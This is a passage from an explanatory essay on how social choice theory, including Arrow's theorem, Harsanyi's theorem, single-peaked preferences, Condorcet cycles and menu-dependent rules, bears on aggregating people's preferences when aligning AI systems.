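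They also show that a compromise can leave everyone dissatisfied. Suppose each group gives its favourite act a score of 1 and the other groups' favourites a score of 0.1, and is satisfied if its average score is at least 0.5. If there are two groups and the system performs each favourite half of the time, each group gets 0.55, which is enough. With three groups and an even split, each gets only 0.4, so none is satisfied. The even split is chosen for fairness. Maximizing the total score does not require it, because always choosing one group's favourite gives scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the same 1.2.

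The argument does not use Arrow's theorem, though Habib and colleagues cite it as an inspiration. It classifies acts only as acceptable or unacceptable, with no ranking of three alternatives and no independence condition. It also supports only one kind of local aggregation, by group rather than by situation. The groups disagree about the same act in the same situation, so separating situations does not resolve their conflict. Giving each group its own policy could, provided that the groups don't mind what the others' systems do. Habib and colleagues themselves propose systems that represent several moral views side by side, allow vetoes, and have an explicit procedure for settling conflicts.

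### Values without a common scale

One reason Tan and colleagues give for aggregating within a context would apply even if only one person existed. They argue that people are usually willing to put their values on a single scale in narrow tasks, so a reward function can represent what they want there, but that it can't do so across life as a whole. Someone buying groceries can weigh quality against price, and someone planning a trip can weigh time against comfort. The same person may be unable to rank a democratic country where they risk severe poverty against a country with material security but no political freedom. They need not be indifferent between the two. If they were, a small pay rise in the second country would make them prefer it, and it may not. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them both.

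They interpret annotators' judgments similarly. An annotator who marks one reply as better is usually judging how well it follows the instructions or how harmless it is. This judges how good it is as a certain kind of reply, and doesn't settle what would be best, all things considered, for the annotator or anyone else. A reward model trained on such judgments may be a reasonable guide in the setting they came from, but there is little reason to expect it to work across settings.

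This reason is independent of Arrow's theorem and challenges the theorem's assumption that each person has a complete ranking of the alternatives. If people have no complete ranking across contexts, universal aggregation lacks the input it needs, even before different people's views have to be combined.

Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems affecting many people follow norms for each social role they fill, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant would meet a shared standard of good assistance, which might include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others. Such norms need not give equal weight to every preference. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users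 would enjoy it.

Much of their case is practical. They doubt that any developer has an incentive to serve all of humanity impartially, and they cite results suggesting that a central planner could not compute the best outcome anyway. They also think people will agree more easily on standards for a particular system than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

The parties may not agree. Tan and colleagues answer that where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own system. Where negotiation is too burdensome, developers could use the terms people would have agreed to. Systems with large effects on outsiders are the difficult cases, and for these they hope for at least minimal safety standards. Negotiating a norm is also a collective choice, often among three or more drafts, so the method for choosing one still needs to be justified.

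### The objection to one standard for everyone

Leibo and colleagues argue that a system that has to suit every audience pleases none of them. Its developers have to choose behaviour that is safe in the least forgiving setting, so it sounds as bland as a corporate customer-service agent. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps that run on the same model, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. Someone who opens the comedy app and then complains about a joke can fairly be asked why they opened it. The choice of app indicates which norms apply, although the model's abilities are the same in both.

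In a later paper, several of the same researchers criticize the assumption that they think lies behind the search for a universal standard. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without it, they think AI developers should follow four principles:

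- give systems rich information about the situation they are in
- let communities shape the norms of the systems they use
- keep updating those norms through feedback
- spread authority over AI behaviour among users, developers, platforms and regulators

The first principle is about situations and the second is about groups. Leibo and colleagues argue against convergence by pointing to moral disagreements that have survived more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason to design for disagreement. It doesn't prove that people would still disagree under ideal conditions, but the practical proposal doesn't need that proof because AI won't be built under ideal conditions.

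Leibo and colleagues raised a harder problem in 2024. Users of one app may be outraged that another app with different norms exists at all. People then have preferences about what happens in other groups' contexts, so separating the groups doesn't end the dispute. The 2025 paper relies on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to manage such conflicts. Courts and legislatures often make decisions that bind everyone, so some collective choice has to happen above the level of the separate communities.

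Neither paper derives its case for local standards from Arrow's theorem. The 2024 paper discusses the theorem but applies it to competing influences within one person, as in the holiday example.

### The case for one objective

The best-known universalist proposal in AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Under this proposal, a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up closer together. One motivation is fairness, since Yudkowsky held that the programmers deserve no more say than anyone else. Another is safety, because it seems better for a very powerful system to pursue a correct objective than whatever compromise holds locally.

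Baum replies that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover. The aggregate depends on whose views the designers include, how they measure those views and how they combine them. The designers must decide all this before the system starts learning. The objection also applies to local aggregation, because someone has to draw the boundaries between contexts and choose a rule for each.

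Another argument for a single objective comes from decision theory. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a would pay a little for each exchange, and could end up with the option they started with and less money. This is known as a money pump, and it gives an agent a reason to avoid cyclic preferences. It is less clear that it also gives a reason to have complete preferences. Tan and colleagues cite work showing that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down.

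The main mathematical argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences over risky prospects, such as a fifty-fifty chance of x or y. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that the value of a prospect to them is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose that society's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Finally, suppose that society follows any unanimous preference or indifference. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

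U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights are the same for every outcome x. To see why the formula is a sum, suppose everyone is indifferent between two prospects. Society is then indifferent too, so its utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A fifty-fifty gamble between two prospects gives each person the average of their two utilities, and it must also give society the average of its two. Only weighted sums, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, preserve averages in this way. Because society follows unanimous preferences, we can take the weights to be zero or positive.

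Harsanyi's theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it uses utilities where Arrow allows only rankings. It doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, since a person who didn't know whose life they would have should give each life the same probability. Equal weights mean little unless different people's utilities are measured in the same unit, so his argument needs the comparisons between people that Arrow rejected. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes, the available rules depend on which of these comparisons are possible, so a universalist who accepts them can avoid the impossibility without dividing anything into contexts.

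Researchers are still developing this approach. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. It derives ways to maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and illustrates them with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. The limits on harm address the common objection that, when utilities are added up, large benefits to many people can outweigh a disaster for a few.

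The fixed weights in Harsanyi's theorem are the part that conflicts with local aggregation. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant and must decide how it gives health advice and what kind of jokes it tells.

| Decision | Option | Gain to Ana | Gain to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Detailed | 2 | 0 |
| Health advice | Brief | 0 | 3 |
| Jokes | Dry | 3 | 0 |
| Jokes | Silly | 0 | 2 |

The rule for health advice counts Ana's gains double, so detailed advice wins by 4 to 3. The rule for jokes counts Ben's gains double, so silly jokes win by 4 to 3. Ana and Ben then gain 2 each, but with brief advice and dry jokes they would each have gained 3. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they produce a result that both people like less than one they could have had. No single pair of positive weights, used for both decisions, would have selected both detailed advice and silly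 jokes.

Although this example does not require comparing Ana with Ben, each of them must be able to add a gain in health advice to a gain in jokes. Tan and colleagues deny that people can always compare their own gains in this way. Most people probably can for two features of the same chatbot, and changing the weights between contexts then risks missing gains that everyone would have welcomed. But a person may have no common scale for gains as different as political freedom and material security, so there may be no fact about which package they prefer.

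## Whether the theorem applies inside a single context

The argument for exempting local aggregation from Arrow's theorem is that the theorem is about a single ranking for all situations, while local aggregation produces a separate ranking in each context and none across contexts.

The first step is wrong, though the second is correct. A single context has everything the theorem requires: options X_c, people N_c and a rule F_c for combining their rankings. None of the five conditions involves a second context.

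### One context is enough

The "unrestricted domain" condition concerns only the ways of ranking one given set of alternatives. Three possible replies to one question about headaches satisfy it if people could rank them in any order. The name probably misleads people because it sounds as if one rule must cover every subject.

Someone could try to save the argument by treating a, b and c as labels for different alternatives on different occasions, so that the variety of occasions would produce the variety of profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reading non-standard and unwise. This reading wouldn't help local aggregation anyway, because if no good method exists for one fixed set of alternatives, presumably none works repeatedly as the alternatives change.

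We can therefore apply the theorem to each context separately. If a context has at least three options and its people might rank them in any way, its rule must violate social ordering, weak Pareto or IIA there, or else have a local dictator. Different contexts can have different dictators, so nobody has to dictate everything. For example, Ana could decide everything about health advice and Ben everything about jokes. This is harmless if each context concerns only the person who decides it, such as the font size on their own screen, but it is a poor solution if Ana and Ben both need health advice.

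Arrow's theorem can apply within a single context even if preferences there are partly restricted. Suppose the context has a thousand options, and people's preferences are unrestricted only among a, b and c. By IIA, the social ranking of these three depends only on how people rank them, so the rule contains a smaller rule for three alternatives with an unrestricted domain. If the larger rule also satisfies social ordering and weak Pareto, so does the smaller one, and by Arrow's theorem one person dictates the ranking of a, b and c.

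A chatbot's prompt easily allows three such options. A request for a wedding speech has countless possible replies, and each guest could rank them in any order. Narrowing the context, say to speeches by the bride's sister at a small wedding, still leaves countless replies.

### Many issues and a sample of opinions

In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves a version of this result in a setting closer to AI training. A large population has opinions on many issues, each with the same number of possible outcomes. Nobody can ask every person about every issue, so the mechanism receives only a random sample. Each item in the sample is one person's ranking of the outcomes of one issue, much as each entry in a preference dataset records one annotator's judgment about one prompt. From the sample, the mechanism produces a social ranking for each issue. It never compares outcomes of different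 issues, so this is a form of local aggregation.

Qiu's weak impossibility theorem assumes that each issue has at least three outcomes and that the mechanism may return any combination of rankings. No mechanism then meets all three of these conditions, each of which must hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows:

- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers x to y on some issue, the mechanism does not return a combination that swapping x and y would bring into line with this preference.
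- Independence: if two populations differ only on one issue, and the same share of each prefers x to y there, the mechanism orders x and y the same way for both.
- Convergence: if the population is not evenly split between x and y, the mechanism settles on one order of the two.

The list doesn't include non-dictatorship because the sampling already guarantees it. The mechanism does not use people's identities, so two groups of equal size have equal influence.

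The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a single shared ranking on one issue. No pair of outcomes can then be tied, so with a large enough sample the mechanism produces a definite ranking and behaves like an ordinary rule with one voter per bloc. Because the issues do not constrain one another, Qiu can examine this one in isolation. Arrow's theorem then implies that some bloc must be a dictator, which is impossible because equal blocs have equal influence.

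The theorem is called "weak" because it assumes that the issues are independent. Qiu's strong theorem allows some combinations of rankings to be forbidden. Qiu gives the example of a jury trying three defendants, one for a burglary of $5,000, one for a burglary of $50,000 and one for fraud. For each defendant, the jury ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment. The jury considers it unfair to treat the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one, so some combinations of rankings are forbidden.

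Qiu calls the order "x above y" privileged for a defendant if, whenever a permitted combination has y above x for that defendant, swapping the two gives another permitted combination. Making the recommendation more lenient for the smaller burglary or harsher for the larger one never creates the unfairness. The fraud case is unrelated to the others, so any swap is permitted. In the table, an arrow from x to y means that "x above y" is privileged.

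| Defendant | Privileged orders | Loop of three? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller burglary | acquittal → service → imprisonment | No |
| Larger burglary | imprisonment → service → acquittal | No |
| Fraud | all pairs, in both directions | Yes |

An issue is cyclically privileged if its arrows form a loop through at least three outcomes. Qiu proves that the arrows are transitive, so every pair of outcomes in such a loop has arrows in both directions. The mechanism can then put those outcomes in any order without affecting anything else. According to the strong theorem, one such issue, like the fraud case here, rules out every mechanism that meets Pareto efficiency and adapted versions of independence and convergence.

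This counts against the argument that local aggregation can escape Arrow's theorem by treating contexts as independent. Independence makes the fraud case cyclically privileged. The two burglaries avoid a loop because the jury links them.

The other half of the theorem is less informative. For any set of arrows without a loop of three, Qiu constructs at least one collection of permitted combinations, with those arrows and possibly more, for which an acceptable mechanism exists. Whether one exists for every such collection is an open question. In addition, the adapted conditions apply only to pairs with arrows in both directions. Neither burglary has such a pair in the table, so any mechanism satisfies independence and convergence there.

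### Contexts with two options

The theorem does not apply to a context with only two options. Majority rule then meets all of Arrow's conditions, and it can settle any number of separate yes-or-no questions. A plausible example is whether a school's chatbot may discuss pupils' grades with their parents.

Preference data can involve more than two alternatives even when it is collected in pairs. An annotator may see only two replies at a time, but the developer wants a model that can choose among all possible replies. Votes comparing a with b, b with c and c with a all concern the same three alternatives, and their results can form a cycle.

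Someone also has to reduce the options to two. Majority rule is fair between those two, but it doesn't ensure that they were chosen fairly. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each option wins in one of the possible pairs, so whoever picks the pair can decide the winner.

### Preferences with a common structure

People in one context may disagree only in certain ways. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take another painkiller. The chatbot can refuse to answer and recommend a pharmacist (r), give general information about doses (g), or name a specific dose (s), in order from most cautious to most direct. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite reply and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction along this order.

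| Contest | Ana (sgr) | Ben (rgs) | Cleo (gsr) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g against s | s | g | g | g wins 2–1 |
| g against r | g | r | g | g wins 2–1 |
| s against r | s | r | s | s wins 2–1 |

The majorities give the ranking gsr. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of people, single-peaked preferences always lead to a majority ranking, and that the favourite of the median person, here Cleo, comes first. In a vote between her favourite and anything more direct, Cleo and everyone whose favourite is more cautious than hers form a majority. Against anything more cautious, she forms a majority with everyone whose favourite is more direct. Cleo isn't a dictator so long as other profiles are possible in which someone else is in the middle.

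With an even number of people, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive. Suppose the order along the line is b, c, a, and one person ranks the options cab while another ranks them bca. Both prefer c to a, but b ties with each of them, and a transitive ranking would then require c and a to tie as well. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

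Sen found a more general condition in 1966, called value restriction. For every three alternatives, everyone must agree that a particular one is not the best, or that it is not the worst, or that it is not in the middle. To see why this prevents cycles, suppose that nobody is indifferent and that majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Any two majorities have at least one person in common, so someone prefers both a to b and b to c, which gives the ranking abc. By the same reasoning, someone has bca and someone has cab. Across these three rankings, each alternative is first once, second once and last once, which value restriction rules out.

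Ruling out majority cycles of three options also rules out longer ones, because Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any majority cycle contains a cycle of three. Value restriction therefore guarantees a majority ranking when the number of people is odd and no individual ranks two options equally. Single-peaked preferences are a special case of value restriction, since of any three options on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last.

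In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined how often preferences have such a structure in AI benchmarks, treating performance metrics as voters and language models as alternatives. Their main data cover 57 test subjects, from abstract algebra to business ethics. Across many combinations of models and metrics, majority voting gave a transitive ranking in about 94 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for matching random rankings. The table shows their results for sets of three metrics.

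| Metrics used as voters | Single-peaked | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The three accuracy metrics in the first row differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting they tolerate in an answer, so they are nearly the same voter counted three times, which makes that row's result less impressive. In the last row, the metrics measure different things and most profiles are not single-peaked, yet about four in five profiles have a transitive majority ranking. In another collection of benchmarks, only 4 of the 80 datasets met any of the sufficient conditions that Gordienko and colleagues tested, although 40 had a well-behaved majority ranking.

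The pattern in metrics may not hold for people, but it suggests how narrowing a context might help. If everyone in a context is judging the same quality, such as how cautious a medical answer should be, their preferences are more likely to be structured. This is a better argument for local aggregation than the one at the start of this section, but it depends on facts about the people and options in each context, which someone has to check. Replies also usually differ in several ways at once. If people care about caution, length and tone, there may be no single line on which everyone's preferences have one peak.

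Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. People who talk a question through can come to agree on what they disagree about, such as the trade-off between caution and directness, without agreeing on an answer. The political theorists Christian List and John Dryzek argue that deliberation can help even if preferences do not become fully single-peaked, and a 2013 study by List and colleagues found evidence that this shift sometimes happens (both are cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Annotators who judge replies on their own have no such discussion.

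Some other restrictions do not help. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) reviews results showing that Arrow's impossibility generally still holds when preferences are continuous and convex, as economists often assume. Continuous means that tiny changes in an outcome never reverse a clear preference, and convex roughly means that mixing good outcomes gives a good outcome. The impossibility also holds when there are at least four alternatives and people rank lotteries over them by expected utility.

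Brandl and Brandt avoid Arrow's impossibility by using lotteries and giving up transitivity. In their example, 100 delegates vote on four budget proposals. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Their rule chooses a mixture of one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, which no other mixture beats. The rule satisfies versions of weak Pareto and IIA and treats all delegates equally, and they prove it is the only such rule in their setting. A chatbot could carry out a mixture like this by varying its replies.

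But the setting requires a strong assumption. People must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result, regardless of how much better. Suppose someone likes a slightly more than b and thinks c would be a disaster. They must then prefer a 60 percent chance of a and a 40 percent chance of c to getting b for certain, because the gamble gives the better result 60 percent of the time. This assumption may be acceptable when people are choosing between jokes, but not when they are choosing between doses of painkillers.

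### Comparing people's utilities

Allowing interpersonal comparisons of utility is another way to avoid Arrow's result, but cardinal utilities alone are not enough, because IIA limits attention to two options at a time. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for x and 0 for y. If her zero point and unit are only conventions, we can change these numbers to 1 and 0, or 7 and 6, or any other pair with x higher, so they show only that she prefers x. A third option, z, would make the size of the gap meaningful, since Ana might prefer x to y by twice as much as she prefers y to z. But under IIA we can't use z to rank x against y, so we have no more information than Arrow's rankings already provide.

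If we can compare utilities between people, there are many acceptable rules. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, give a formula that covers the main ones for a group of n people with positive utilities:

W(x) = ((U₁(x)^q + … + Uₙ(x)^q) / n)^(1/q)

The number q controls how much the rule favours people who are badly off. At q = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. The formula approaches the geometric mean as q approaches 0, and the utility of the worst-off person as q falls towards minus infinity. Suppose option x gives Ana 9 and Ben 1, while option y gives each of them 4.

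| Rule | x | y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 5 | 4 | x |
| Geometric mean (q → 0) | 3 | 4 | y |
| Worst-off person (q → −∞) | 1 | 4 | y |

The choice among these rules still depends on which comparisons are possible. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that asking people to report utilities on a scale with fixed limits doesn't make the utilities comparable. Two people who both answer "8 out of 10" may differ greatly in how satisfied they are.

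A weaker kind of comparison is sometimes enough. Suppose people grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and we rank the options by median grade. Here are three people whose rankings form Condorcet's cycle.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | excellent | poor | acceptable | acceptable |
| b | good | excellent | poor | good |
| c | poor | acceptable | good | acceptable |

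Option b comes first, and a and c tie. The median grades of a and b do not depend on anyone's opinion of c, so the method satisfies a version of IIA for grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions when the number of people is odd. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover this kind of voting.

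The grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" could be another's "poor", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. A narrow context may help here too. Programmers can probably agree on what makes a bug fix "acceptable" more easily than a whole society can agree on what makes a life acceptable. As with single-peaked preferences, separating one context from others would not be enough, because its members would also need to share an understanding of the grades.

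### Choosing only a winner

A chatbot usually gives one reply, so it may not need a full ranking of the alternatives. Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to social choice functions, but similar theorems do.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the best-known theorem about manipulation. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner without using chance, at least three alternatives can win, and people may have any preferences. Then either one person always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or the rule is open to manipulation, meaning that in some situation someone can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

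The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can be derived from Arrow's. Suppose a rule can't be manipulated and picks any alternative that everyone ranks first. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order of the two, and see which one the rule picks. Doing this for every pair produces a social ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. By Arrow's theorem, this ranking has a dictator, and that person also controls the original rule.

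How much manipulation matters depends on who provides the preferences. A contractor who compares recipes for a living has little reason to lie, but activists who know their ratings will shape a chatbot's answers about abortion have a strong one. If preferences are single-peaked, though, choosing the median person's favourite is safe from manipulation. For example, if the options range from cautious to direct answers, someone on the cautious side of the median can only move the result by pretending to be on the direct side, which moves it further from what they want.

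In 1977, Satterthwaite and Eitan Muller published a different theorem, which uses a condition called monotonicity instead of one about lying. Under monotonicity, if x wins and people then change their rankings without moving any alternative from below x to above it, x must still win. If at least three alternatives can win and people can have any strict rankings, only dictatorships are monotonic.

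Plurality voting is an ordinary rule that fails monotonicity in this sense. Suppose three people rank abc, two rank bca and two rank cba. Option a wins with three first places. If the last two people change their ranking to bca, b wins with four. Option a loses even though those two people ranked it last both before and after, and nobody else changed their ranking. Many people would say that b should win after the change, since a majority now puts it first. This kind of monotonicity is therefore easier to reject than resistance to manipulation.

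### If only one profile matters

Another objection is that a context contains particular people with particular preferences, so it shouldn't matter what the rule would do if they wanted something else. The economist Ian Little made a similar argument in 1952. He thought that if people's tastes change, we have a new world and need a new social ranking, which doesn't have to be related to the old one. IIA restricts how a rule's rankings for different preference profiles relate to each other, so it has no effect if there is only one profile.

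For AI systems, the answer depends partly on how developers train them. Developers choose a training method before they collect preferences, then use it on many thousands of prompts. Unlike a committee that already knows everyone's views on one question, they need a method that works for whatever preferences they find.

Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, also published impossibility theorems for a single profile in 1976. These theorems replace IIA with a neutrality condition. If the people who prefer x to y are the same people who prefer z to w, and those who prefer y to x are the same people who prefer w to z, then society must rank x and y in the same way as z and w. The theorems also assume that the alternatives are varied enough for many different patterns of disagreement to occur within the one profile. A prompt with countless possible replies could supply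 this variety, because different sets of replies would divide people differently.

Neutrality is a very strong condition. Suppose Peter and Paul are dividing ten chocolates, and each only wants more for himself. For any two divisions, Paul prefers the one that gives him more and Peter prefers the other, so every pair has the same pattern of preferences. If it is socially better to move one chocolate from Peter, who has all ten, to Paul, who has none, then by neutrality it must also be socially better to give Peter's last chocolate to Paul. The only possible social rankings are Paul's, Peter's and a complete tie, and none of them puts five each alone at the top. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with a similar example about chocolate.

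Anyone who thinks facts other than preferences matter, such as who already has the most, can reject neutrality, and without neutrality the single-profile theorems don't apply. For chatbots, the relevant facts might include whether a reply is true or dangerous. A developer who has only a list of rankings would find neutrality harder to reject, because nothing in the list could justify treating two pairs with the same pattern of preferences differently. The theorems are therefore mainly a problem for methods that use only preferences.

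### How often majorities cycle

Political elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for such winners.

| Data | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
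| Online polls | 22,309 | about 26% |

Of the 1,936 elections, 16, or less than 1 percent, had no such winner. One was a three-candidate school board election in Oakland, California, in 2022. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 election for the Minneapolis city council, the cycle among the top three candidates depended on a margin of 15 votes.

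The online polls are a better comparison for AI training. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 voters, while the US elections had five candidates and about 70,000 voters. A poll can also lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie rather than a cycle, and ties are common in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two cases. In its varied collection of rankings, 86 percent had a Condorcet winner, and another 8 percent had an alternative that tied with at least one other but lost to none. In the remaining 6 percent, every alternative lost to another, so there must have been a cycle. Among rankings of cities, this figure was 35 percent.

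These numbers also leave out cycles that occur only among losing replies. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. A system that needs only the best reply can ignore this cycle, but a reward model that must score all four cannot represent it.

Their calculations suggest that both problems get worse as the number of replies grows. In their model of random preferences, the probability that some reply beats all the others approaches zero. With three annotators, it falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of replies, so quadrupling the replies about halves it. Real annotators probably agree more than the model assumes, but actual preference data may not show how often majority cycles occur, since most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judge each.

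If cycles are rare in some context, it is reasonable to use majority voting there with a fallback for the exceptions. The choice of fallback can change the winner. Todd and Volić applied their own method to the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner and compared it with three established methods. Setting ties aside, the established methods always agreed with one another, but the new method agreed with them in only six elections. In Minneapolis, Robin Wonsley Worlobah won under the established methods, while Yusra Arab won under the new one.

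## Letting the social ranking depend on the available options

In Arrow's theorem, the set of alternatives stays fixed while people's preferences vary, but in practice the available alternatives vary too. In the earlier Borda example, where three people rank abc and two rank bca, b wins only while c is available, which many people would call a defect. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that some dependence on other alternatives is reasonable and that allowing it makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. By "context" they mean the information about other alternatives that may affect how society ranks a given pair. This can include which other alternatives are available and people's views about those that aren't.

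### The condition Arrow did not list

In Arrow's framework, a community ranks all the alternatives once and then chooses from whichever are available. This assumes menu independence, meaning that adding or removing available alternatives doesn't change the social ranking of the rest. Menu independence isn't one of Arrow's stated conditions because a social welfare function takes only a profile of individual rankings as input, without a menu, and returns one social ranking for every occasion.

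Once the menu can matter, there are two versions of IIA. The pairwise version, used so far, requires the social order of x and y to depend only on how people rank x against y. The menu-level version is weaker and requires the social ranking of a menu to depend only on people's preferences among the options on that menu. Sakamoto and Tadenuma (2024) point out in *Independent Decisiveness, Dictatorship, and Inter-menu Consistency* that choosing the Borda winner from each menu satisfies the menu-level version, because the points depend only on options on the menu. It violates the pairwise version, since c can affect whether a beats b.

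If we assume menu independence, the difference between menu-level IIA and pairwise IIA disappears. We can rank x and y on a large menu by removing every other option. Their order stays the same by menu independence, and by menu-level IIA it now depends only on how people rank x against y, as pairwise IIA requires.

Arrow's story about crossing out a dead candidate's name is a better argument for the menu-level version, but Pearce (2021) rejects even this argument in *Individual and Social Welfare*. If the winner of an election dies, voters' comparisons of the winner with the other candidates are still evidence about who would be the best replacement.

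### The last apple

The best-known example against menu independence comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket (y) or nothing (x), and politely takes nothing. If the basket holds a second apple (z), the guest takes y. So the guest chooses x over y from one menu and y over x from another, and doing so is not irrational.

Sen also describes someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Here the menu matters because it reveals something about the host.

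Both cases are compatible with a stable ranking. In the second case, tea with a host who offers cocaine is a different outcome from tea with a host who doesn't, so describing the outcomes fully removes the apparent reversal. For the apple, *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) keeps one ranking, with an apple above nothing, and adds a list of choices that good manners forbid. The guest picks the best option that isn't on the list. The examples therefore show that a ranking of options alone can't explain every reasonable choice, but not that the guest's underlying preferences change with the menu.

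They are also about one person. Peitler and Schlag keep each person's preferences over all alternatives fixed and let only the social ranking vary, because a fair compromise may depend on what is feasible. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, study a model closer to the apple example. The model specifies which options are acceptable choices from each menu. They find that whether an impossibility arises depends crucially on how consistent these choices must be.

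### Five conditions that conflict

Peitler and Schlag consider n people and a finite set of possible alternatives. Only some of these alternatives, the menu, are available at a given time. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility theory, so the gaps between one person's utilities have meaning, but different people's utilities have no common unit. The conditions are:

- Rationality: on every menu, society's preferences over lotteries also satisfy expected utility theory.
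- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers x, society does too.
- Anonymity: exchanging preferences between people makes no difference.
- Menu-level IIA.
- Menu independence.

The first three conditions strengthen Arrow's requirements of a social ordering, weak Pareto, and non-dictatorship. With at least two people and three alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions.

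This follows from Arrow's theorem. Menu-level IIA and menu independence together give pairwise IIA, so the social order of x and y depends only on who prefers which. For outcomes without risk, the rule is then an ordinary social welfare function, and people may rank the alternatives in any way. The rule satisfies weak Pareto, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. If Ana is the dictator, swapping her preferences with those of someone who ranks x and y the other way reverses their social order, which violates anonymity. Having utilities instead of rankings does not help, because under pairwise IIA the rule cannot use the size of the differences between them.

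### Two ways to scale utilities

Peitler and Schlag keep rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity, and weaken one of the other two conditions. Both weaker versions use the idea of a comparable alternative. An alternative is comparable to a set if each person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the set, so nobody thinks it better than their favourite in the set or worse than their least favourite.

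The weaker form of menu independence allows the social ranking to change when an alternative leaves the menu, unless that alternative is comparable to those that remain. An alternative's presence can therefore affect the ranking only if it extends the range of outcomes for someone. The weaker form of menu-level IIA also allows views about unavailable alternatives to affect the ranking, but only where those alternatives extend someone's range.

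Each change singles out a version of relative utilitarianism. This method gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, places the rest in between, and adds up the results:

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

Someone who is indifferent between all the options contributes 0 to each.

| Weakened condition | Options that set the scale from 0 to 1 | Name here |
|---|---|---|
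| Menu independence | Those on the menu | Menu rule |
| Menu-level IIA | All possible alternatives | Setting rule |

Peitler and Schlag prove that with n people and at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives (ten for three people), the menu rule is the only one that satisfies the listed conditions with weaker menu independence, and the setting rule is the only one that satisfies them with weaker IIA. With fewer than 2n + 1 alternatives, other rules also meet the conditions.

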